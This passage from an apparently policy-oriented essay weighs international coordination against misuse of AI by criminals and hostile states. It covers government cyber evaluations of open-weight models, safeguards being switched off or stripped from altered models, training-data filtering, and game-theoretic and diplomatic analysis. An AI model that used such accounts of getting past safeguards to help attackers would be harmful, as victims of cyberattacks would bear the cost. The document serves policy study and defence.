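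The 50% in the example also assumes that a banned person can't come back under another name. Criminals use stolen accounts and illegal resellers, so a listed name may be useless within a day. Companies would do better to share payment details, technical traces and patterns of requests, which take longer to change. They would also have to give customers a way to appeal, because under a shared list one company's mistake would shut an innocent person out of most of the best models.

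Strict checks on everyone would be expensive and would annoy many honest people. A developer can instead let anyone use its ordinary models and reserve the most dangerous abilities for customers it has vetted, such as security firms. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, its line of models with strong hacking skills, so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Such checks should exclude the gang, which has no legitimate business to show. They are less likely to exclude the malicious company, which could set up a real security firm and find flaws for clients. It might even ask to join an information exchange to get the collections of prompts that defeat safeguards.

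### Finding the most permissive model

A malicious user can settle for the most capable model that will help, even if more capable models refuse. Chan calls the search for such a model "safety arbitrage". In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much capability a hacker would give up by choosing a permissive model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports their tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

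One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at such work. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

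The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so a real company should be harder to attack.

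The testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. In July, a hacker could therefore choose between a strong model that would often refuse and a much weaker one that wouldn't. The restrictions on the American models were worth having because a hacker who wanted to avoid them had to use the weaker model.

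By the end of the year, the loss was smaller. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's next model with an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well, although neither model completed the institute's hardest network, and Anthropic had a more capable model by then. This fits the institute's earlier estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The testers didn't have to trick or alter Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it refused none of their hacking tasks. Martin reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

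Moonshot had published the weights in November, so it can't recall the copies on other people's machines. Stronger refusals wouldn't have helped for long either, because people already circulate altered versions of open models that refuse almost nothing. Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 under a restrictive licence, according to Data Points' *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such a licence may matter to a business, but a ransomware gang would ignore it.

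### What Moonshot took out

If a developer can't control a model after publication, it has to make the model less dangerous beforehand. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Maier (2026) gives the fullest account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

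It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores of two other models on the same test.

| Model | Solved | Not solved |
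|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they took away only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The model gained 47.7 percentage points with the removals and would have gained 57.2 without them. An attacker could also try more than three times. For most purposes, the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

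DeepSeek's score may explain why Moonshot didn't make deeper cuts. A hacker who found Kimi K3.1 Pro too weak could download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash instead, since it is also an open model. Deeper cuts would have made Kimi perform somewhat worse and given the public little protection unless DeepSeek made them too.

Moonshot justifies the release on the principle that open weights shouldn't push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it places Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Few developers announce such a principle and publish numbers with it, and others could adopt it. But the principle treats the abilities of a closed model with safeguards as if they were already available to everyone, which they aren't. It also sets no upper limit, so if closed models keep improving, it will allow developers to release open weights with any of the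 same abilities three months later.

### Filtering biology out of training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried the same approach on biology and got much better results. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the others, they used a program to search each document for terms connected with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small language model to recheck some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering increased the computing required by less than 1%.

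The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that experts consider close to weapons work but harmless in itself. Such tests can mislead, since always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% right on the original set of questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge matched that of the unfiltered model.

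The more important test was whether further training could restore the missing knowledge. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and the models still lagged well behind the unfiltered one. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, not chosen for biology, undid one of the best alternative safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

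The attack took 17 hours on two chips, or about $100 at the rents quoted earlier, so the cost of computing would not prevent a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main constraint. The collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That would probably stop a lone amateur, but it would only delay the sect and add a modest expense.

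Filtering also did little good when the researchers gave the model the relevant passage, because it could then answer from the text. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood both methods of attack used together. The researchers note, however, that someone who can already find the right passage may not gain much from a model that reads it to them. That is true for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model has to combine hundreds of facts.

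These were small models, far weaker than anything on the market in 2026, and answering questions is a long way from making a weapon. The result may not carry over unchanged to a model 400 times the size. Still, the contrast with Moonshot is large enough to need an explanation. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, and fails on general tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Knowledge of a particular virus is a precise fact of this kind, but hacking probably isn't, because a model that thoroughly understands how programs work can often figure out how to break them. A developer could remove virology from a model and keep nearly all of its customers, but would have little to sell if it removed programming.

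This suggests that the rules for open-weight releases should depend on the danger. Developers could agree to filter the most dangerous biology out of training data with little loss to anyone except biologists. Filtering does too little to limit hacking ability, so the main choice there is whether and when to publish the weights.

### Testing before publication

An agreement on when to publish would need a test that all the developers accept, and somebody to run it before the weights are released. In 2026, government assessments came late. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, four days before the date by which Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the next model and promised its weights by 4 November, less than two weeks later. UK AISI did not publish its comparison of that model with Mythos 5 until December,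 when anyone who wanted the model could already have downloaded it.

A shared rule might require a developer to offer a model through its own service for, say, 60 days before publishing the weights. During that time, outside testers could examine the model and retrain it as an attacker would. The developer could see how customers tried to misuse the model, and makers of vulnerable software could use it to look for flaws in their products. If the results were bad, the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

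Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with a better model after about three months, so a sixty-day delay would use up most of the period in which an open model is new. A developer that waited alone would lose users to competitors that released sooner.

### The case for publishing anyway

Many people think that limits on open weights would do more harm than good. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, an article in The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, complains that a few leading developers portray open models as dangerous and their own closed models as everyone's defense. The suspicion is reasonable, since those developers would profit from a ban on free competitors. But it doesn't show that open models are safe, because the tests of Kimi K3 and its successor came from government bodies, which have no models to sell.

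Moonshot's main argument is that open models help defenders, because anyone who maintains old software can use one to search it for flaws, including software that no security expert would ever review. Maier calls this argument "serious and openly made". A hosted model could do the same work, but only for customers whom the developer accepts, and a small hospital may not be a priority. However, attackers get the open model on the same day as defenders, and they need to find only one flaw, while the hospital has to find it, repair it and install the repair on every machine.

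The argument from defence seems fairly strong for hacking, provided that defenders get some time with the model first, because each flaw they repair is gone for good. It is much weaker for biology, because a virologist with an open model can't fix weaknesses in the human body the way a programmer fixes software, and even a fast vaccine takes months.

Open weights are also valuable for research. UK AISI, which has publicised their dangers, lists safety research, private hosting and adaptation to particular tasks among their benefits. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could study them. Developers could give researchers access to closed weights in a secure facility, but the researchers would need permission from the company whose product they might criticise.

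The economic argument for open models is about price and independence. When Kimi K3 came out, Fortune (2026) reported that businesses worldwide were increasingly questioning what they paid for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A university or health ministry in a poor country may be unable to afford advanced AI without a cheaper open model. A government that depends on a hosted American model also has to trust that neither the US government nor the developer will cut off its access.

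None of these benefits requires a model that can explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and few require immediate publication. Narrow, temporary limits would therefore do the least damage. Supporters of open weights can fairly answer that governments rarely keep restrictions narrow, and that companies with closed models will lobby to widen them.

### What rivals will agree to

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete for the same customers, announced that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they aren't publishing their methods. Both are also adding safeguards to stop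 their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

This is a good example of what premise 2 requires, and it happened without a treaty. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Neither company could have sold the findings to ordinary customers, both rely on the cryptography in question, and publication would have brought each more blame than profit. Both were also American and could go to the same government.

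The two companies also don't expect the secret to last. They note that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research, and they are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027. Two groups found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could too, and others can now learn from the announcement that there is something to find. A company that had published its models' weights would have had no comparable way to add safeguards afterwards.

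Withholding a model is harder than withholding a finding because the model is the product. Suppose two developers each decide whether to publish a dangerous model. Publishing is worth 3 to a developer if the other holds back, and 1 if both publish. If either publishes, both suffer some harm, perhaps through lawsuits or attacks on their own systems. The table shows the result for one developer.

| Harm | Its choice | If the other withholds | If the other publishes |
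|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | publish | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | withhold | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | publish | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | withhold | 0 | −4 |

With a harm of 2, each developer does better by publishing, whatever the other does. Both therefore publish and get −1, although each would get 0 if both withheld. A promise to withhold isn't enough unless somebody enforces it. With a harm of 4, each developer prefers to withhold as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so a credible promise may be enough.

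Developers should therefore find it easier to agree on the worst dangers, such as pandemic pathogens, than on hacking. But the table includes only the harm that falls on developers, and most victims of a cyberattack have no connection to the company whose model the attacker used. If a developer had to pay for some of the damage, its losses would be closer to society's, and more agreements would hold without enforcement. The table doesn't apply to the malicious company, because it may regard the harm as a benefit.

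Competition law is an obstacle even for developers that want to cooperate. Authorities in the United States and Europe are wary when competitors agree to limit what they offer, as they would in a pact against publishing certain models. They are also wary when competitors agree to refuse the same customers, and a shared list of banned users can look like such an agreement. They have good reason to be wary, because a safety pact among the owners of closed models could also protect their prices. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions that the Forum spent a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what they would share.

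Developers face less antitrust risk when they warn each other about attacks. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. American banks have stronger protection, because a law passed after the September 11 attacks lets them tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. A similar law could let AI companies share information about banned users and perhaps agree to delay publication, while a regulator checks that they don't use the law to fix prices. Each country would have to pass its own version, and Moonshot and DeepSeek would still have to be willing to take part.

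## Cooperation among states and the problem of the holdout

Each government can bind only its own companies. A law that lets American companies pool their lists of banned customers doesn't apply in China, nor would a Chinese limit on open-weight models apply in the United States. Premise 3 of the case for coordination, that the holders of chips and models will keep their agreement, therefore depends largely on governments. They all have to enforce it year after year, even when they suspect that others are breaking it, because a rogue actor needs only one of them to fail.

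### One willing supplier is enough

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of problem in a 1983 article about an imaginary island called Anarchia. Each citizen owns a slice of the island and decides how high to build the sea wall along its coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everybody, so everyone is only as protected as the citizen who builds least. Hirshleifer contrasted this weakest-link problem with "best-shot" problems, in which only the largest contribution counts.

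Scott Barrett, another economist, applied these ideas to states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One of his examples of a weakest-link problem is smallpox eradication. As long as the virus circulated in even one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The eradication campaign cost about $300 million, roughly a third of which came from abroad, because rich countries remained at risk while the virus circulated in poor ones.

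Unlike a virus, a malicious buyer looks for the weakest country. Suppose such a buyer tries ten suppliers, any of which could sell it what it needs. If each refuses 95% of the time, the chance that at least one serves it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If nine always refuse and the tenth refuses only half the time, the chance is 50%. The last column of the table assumes that any member of the agreement that refuses the buyer warns the other members, who then all refuse too. It also assumes that a tenth supplier that refuses only half the time is a holdout and ignores the warnings.

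| Nine suppliers refuse | The tenth refuses | Buyer succeeds, no warnings | Buyer succeeds, members share warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 40% | 5% |
| 95% | 50% | 68% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Shared warnings are extremely useful when every supplier takes part, but much less useful when one stays outside. With warnings in place, making the nine members' checks perfect lowers the buyer's chance of success from 53% to 50%, while bringing the holdout into the agreement and up to the members' current standard lowers it to 5%.

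A holdout can seriously weaken an agreement only if it has something a rogue actor wants. Few countries can supply the best chips or models, but almost any country could provide a place to work, a bank account or police who ignore what the actor is doing. An agreement on chips therefore needs only a handful of members, while nearly every country would have to join one on safe havens.

Finding a hidden project is closer to a best-shot problem. If ten intelligence agencies each have an independent 20% chance of discovering it, the chance that at least one does is 89%, and that agency can tell the others. A lazy or hostile state doesn't prevent this unless the project is on its territory, where a raid may require its consent.

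Even states that all want protection may fail to get it. Suppose that enforcing the agreement costs each of ten states 4, and that each gains 10 if all ten enforce it and nothing otherwise. A state should then enforce only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other nine will. If it considers each of them 90% reliable, the chance is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so it should not enforce. At 95% reliability the chance is 63%, and it should. This is an extreme case, because partial enforcement usually has some value, but it shows why verification matters even among governments that have no wish to cheat.

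### Why a state might stay out

Some states would stay out for profit. A small country with cheap electricity and few other industries could earn a lot by hosting data centres that rent out computing power without vetting customers, much as some islands have earned a living from bank secrecy. Such a country would gladly accept the malicious company with $1 billion as a customer.

Other states may be willing to cooperate but unable to. In May 2000, a computer worm called ILOVEYOU spread to millions of machines around the world within days. Investigators traced it to a student in Manila, but prosecutors had to drop the case because the Philippines had no law against what he had done. The country passed one within weeks. Qi thinks many developing countries are in a similar position with AI, since they lack the regulators and police to deal with misuse. He warns that even small groups could cause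 disruption there that spreads across borders.

Distrust can keep a state from joining an agreement even when it has the means and a reason to join. Qi also warns that rules focused on restriction could widen technology gaps and make it harder for poorer countries to catch up. A government that suspects the rules are really meant to keep poorer countries behind may refuse to enforce them, even if it opposes terrorism.

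The hardest holdout to deal with is a state that finds the dangerous group useful. Russia has long tolerated ransomware gangs that attack foreigners and leave Russians alone. In January 2022, at the request of the United States, its security service arrested 14 people it linked to the REvil gang. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation soon ended. The arrests suggest that Russia had earlier chosen not to act, since it could find the gang when it wanted to.

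### What could change its mind

Barrett's favourite example of a treaty that won over reluctant states is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members agreed to stop trading in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. From 1990, rich members also paid for poorer ones to switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and today every member of the United Nations belongs. The trade restrictions and the payments worked together because countries would lose markets if they stayed out and could join at very little cost.

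An agreement on AI could copy this by selling the best chips only to members, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would. It could also pay for inspectors and cybercrime police in countries that can't afford them. Access to technology has already changed behaviour in at least one case. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The United States used this leverage against China rather than terrorists, but it could make similar demands about screening customers.

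Money laundering is a closer comparison for safe havens. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes lists of countries with inadequate controls on dirty money. It has no police and cannot impose fines, but banks read the lists. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by about 7.6% of its national income. Many countries have tightened their laws to get off the list, but North Korea, which was already isolated, has been on the stricter list for years.

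These methods suit different holdouts. Losing access to chips or banks should worry a state that stays out to make money, and aid should help one with weak police. A distrustful state may want a part in writing the rules before it accepts either. A state that uses a group as its proxy gets something from the group that aid can't replace, so other governments may have only the threats of punishment discussed earlier. None of these methods works well against the United States or China, because other countries can't withhold enough from them. If either stays out, it must be because it sees no interest in joining.

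### Whether the two rivals want the same thing

Brookings and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. In January 2026, four of its participants published essays on whether the United States and China could cooperate against non-state actors. They agree that the danger is real and that cooperation would help, but they disagree on how far cooperation could go.

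Chan is the most confident that the two countries could adopt the guidelines, information-sharing and hotline he proposes, though he thinks each government would need new institutions at home to make them work. In a later interview, Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, he says the guidelines would be non-binding and the information-sharing "limited". He thinks none of this requires broad trust, but he doesn't expect either country to accept binding limits on its military uses of AI.

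O'Hanlon supports Chan's measures but doubts that they will be enough, noting that governments have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He thinks such efforts will succeed only if the major powers stop using advanced technologies against each other. He ends with what he calls a provocation, that China and Taiwan should find a way to coexist that both can accept within the lifetimes of most of his readers.

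Recent history supports him on the link between Taiwan and ransomware. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China suspended cooperation with the United States on illegal drugs and cross-border crime, even though both countries still opposed drug trafficking. They resumed the work on drugs only after their presidents met in November 2023.

Qi wants to start with small steps that build trust. He would have both countries adopt similar safeguards for chemical and biological questions, hold limited technical exchanges and work through hypothetical crises together. His conditions are that the talks address specific dangers, proceed in stages and allow for economic development. He thinks agreements between governments won't be enough, because companies, researchers and individual programmers control so much of the technology. His model is public health,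 where laboratories, governments and international bodies warn one another about outbreaks.

Zheng calls cooperation between China and the United States "necessary" but "far from sufficient". Nuclear controls kept weapons from terrorists by restricting materials, making governments responsible for what happened on their territory, and establishing that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. He thinks material controls can't play the same role for a technology as widespread as AI, and that malicious users would move to less regulated systems if the two countries alone tightened their rules. He would therefore use a bilateral understanding as the start of a wider agreement.

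Zheng's conclusion fits the ten-supplier example, but how well it applies elsewhere depends on the danger. For models near the frontier, an agreement between two countries would cover most of the suppliers, at least for now. It would do little about models that are already public, or about a gang in a third country. "Necessary" seems right in nearly every case, because caution by other governments could not make up for an American or Chinese developer publishing a model capable of designing a pandemic.

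Even so, a danger to both countries may be greater for one than the other. Suppose a Chinese company wants to publish an open-weight model that hackers will misuse. Publication is worth 20 units to China, and the resulting attacks will do 10 units of harm to China and 30 to the United States. China gains 10 by allowing publication, but the two countries together lose 20. If the model would instead help somebody start a pandemic that does 10,000 units of harm to each country, China would forbid publication even without an agreement.

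With the hacking model, a bargain is possible in principle, because China should accept any offer worth more than 10 and the United States should be willing to give up to 30. But China would most like advanced chips and access to the best American models, and neither is easy for Washington to offer. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that by July 2026 about 150 organisations in 15 countries were using Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

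Each side has also suggested that the other is negotiating out of weakness. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, according to TechCentral. By that summer, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining an advantage, Asia Times (2026) reported. A government that believes its rival is negotiating from weakness may well wait for a better offer.

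### What the United States and China have agreed

MacCarthy and Schonander partly blame the failure of the May 2024 Geneva talks on who attended. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, also reports that China saw the talks as part of stabilising the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. That November in Lima, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, an understanding Zheng calls largely symbolic.

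Before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, US Treasury officials said publicly that he and Xi Jinping would discuss AI and "threats from nonstate actors", according to Hass and Chan. During the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". This is the clearest statement by either government that it wants to do what premise 2 describes, but it comes from an interview. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed, more generally, to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI.

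The next round took four months to arrange. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, called it the first official meeting between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Bessent led the American side. According to an analysis from Fudan University, trade negotiators had taken over coordinating AI issues because they already met often and had a stable channel. The analysis predicted that this would tilt the talks towards export controls and other trade matters. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that the officials met in New York before Xi's state visit to Washington and discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

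The visit produced the only commitments that both governments have put in writing. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and the Chinese State Council's text. Both establish a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ only slightly, in that the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026", and the American text uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Neither passage mentions non-state actors, defines an incident or provides for inspections or penalties.

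*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new U.S.-China AI safety channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the Trump-Xi summit, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

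ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Each country would still be free to publish whatever models it liked.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on its risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account, reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Xinhua's longer Chinese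 account adds that Trump called for closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Neither Xinhua account mentions non-state actors, a session of the AI dialogue or any new safety mechanism.

A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither of Xinhua's accounts includes this agreement, though it fits Xi's general remark about human control.

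| Meeting in 2026 | Commitment | Who announced it | Announced means of checking or enforcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Dialogue between governments on AI | China's Foreign Ministry | None |
| Beijing, May | Protocol to keep models from non-state actors | Bessent, in an interview | None |
| Washington, September | AI dialogue and incident channel | Both governments, in writing | None |
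| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in major military operations | Bessent, in an interview | None |
| Shenzhen, November | Action plan for "strategic stability" | Xinhua | None |

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will compete with AI for their attention there, since the truce in their trade war expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

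### What a hotline can't do

An incident channel could still be useful if criminals disguised an attack on one country as the work of the other, as Chan fears. A quick call might prevent a dangerous mistake and help the police catch the criminals, but it would not make any supplier refuse them in the first place.

The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) focuses on regular contact for a similar reason, that an emergency is a bad time to begin a relationship. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that leaders' support alone creates "a channel rather than a process". Somebody has to be able to test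 models, decide what counts as serious, and get permission to act.

American experts disagree about how much more to attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants safety agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed limits in several areas, including the theft of models and their use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both too ambitious. They would have specialists from each government exchange testing methods and safeguards without bargaining, and each country would adopt whatever it found useful for its own reasons.

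Their approach has a good chance of surviving a bad year in relations between the two countries, because neither side makes concessions it could later withdraw. It could also work well against biological dangers. If American testers showed their Chinese colleagues how cheaply developers can filter hazardous biology out of training data, China might want its own companies to do the same.

The approach does much less about hacking. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss ways to make open-weight models safer, but they would not press China to restrict them, and they reject any exchange of chips for such restrictions. Their position makes political sense, since China would probably see a demand for limits as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, and the US government itself has encouraged open models since July 2025. But criminals with little money depend on open models, and in the example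 above China has no reason to withhold one unless it gets something in return. Leaving restrictions out of the talks makes them easier to hold, but it also makes the ransomware gang less likely to lose access to open models.

In a commentary from Tsinghua University's CISS, the centre that runs the unofficial dialogue with Brookings, Chinese observers regret that China has not set out clear public goals for the official dialogue. As a result, the United States has supplied much of the agenda. This is a practical weakness as well as a diplomatic one, because a state is more likely to enforce the results of talks if it helped to choose the subjects.

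### The United Nations and the rival clubs

In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Later that year, Trager and several colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell it chips. The proposal, which no government has adopted, applies the Montreal Protocol's method to AI. It deals directly with holdouts, because a country that tolerated a malicious company would put all its other AI exports at risk.

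Governments have instead created bodies to study and discuss AI. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts report on the evidence but don't prescribe policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. Both deal only with non-military AI. The dialogue held its first session in Geneva in the summer of 2026, open to all 193 member states and informed by the panel's first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

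Neither body can order a state to do anything. Zheng wants China and the United States to have both bodies explicitly address non-state actors and spell out what states must do to prevent misuse. That would be a fairly modest addition, since Security Council Resolution 1540 already obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. A scientific panel could also help with distrust, because a government that suspects American or Chinese warnings are self-interested might believe the same warning from 40 scientists chosen from around the world.

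The United States is the main obstacle to anything stronger. In September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump made similar remarks in Shenzhen and thinks regulation could hamper innovation. Xi is much more enthusiastic about global rules, but he gives up little by supporting them, because they don't exist yet and Chinese companies still publish some of the strongest open-weight models in the world.

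Countries are forming separate groups. Government institutes that test AI models set up an international network without China in November 2024. China has proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, according to Asia Times. The G7, a group of rich democracies, has discussed a coalition led by the United States. Each group could spread good practice among its own members. Qi hopes the United States and China will help poorer countries build up their regulators and police, which the two could do separately.

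Separate groups are a serious problem for dealing with holdouts, however. Suppose a state earns 10 a year by sheltering the malicious company, and access to American chips and cloud services is worth 15 to it. If the United States threatens to cut off that access, the state should expel the company. But if China would replace two-thirds of the loss, the state would lose only 5 and should keep the company. China might do this just to gain a customer, even if it disapproved of the company, and the United States could just as easily rescue a state that China was trying to punish.

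## What controls on nuclear, biological and cyber threats have achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals with thousands of nuclear weapons each when they jointly promoted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and no terrorist group has ever detonated a nuclear weapon. This is probably the most encouraging precedent for international coordination on AI. But it supports such coordination only if controls are the reason terrorists have not used nuclear weapons, and if AI resembles uranium in the ways that made those controls work. Efforts against biological weapons and ransomware have a weaker record, and some routes to a dangerous AI system look more like developing those than building a nuclear weapon.

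### Fissile material

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known as fissile material. Making either takes an industrial plant that no terrorist group has ever had, so a group would have to steal the material or buy it. Unlike a model's weights, the material can't be copied.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of nuclear and other radioactive material that has been lost, stolen or smuggled. The database listed 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Of these, 359 were confirmed or likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use, 3,147 probably were not, and the intent behind the other 1,120 is unknown. VOA reported 350 cases in the first group two years earlier, so only nine were added in 2024 and 2025. The IAEA describes confirmed trafficking as rare and mostly opportunistic,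 involving small quantities and sellers who want money.

Few of the cases involve material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. The IAEA counted 18 confirmed incidents of trafficking in highly enriched uranium or plutonium from 1993 to 2004. A few involved kilograms, but most involved very small amounts.

These are good results, but they come from voluntary reports by 145 states, which would not include a sale that nobody noticed. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) adds that only 34 states reported any incidents in 2025. The total rose from 147 to 236 that year because of late reports about earlier incidents. A low count could therefore mean good security or poor reporting, and we can't tell which from the database alone.

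### Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative

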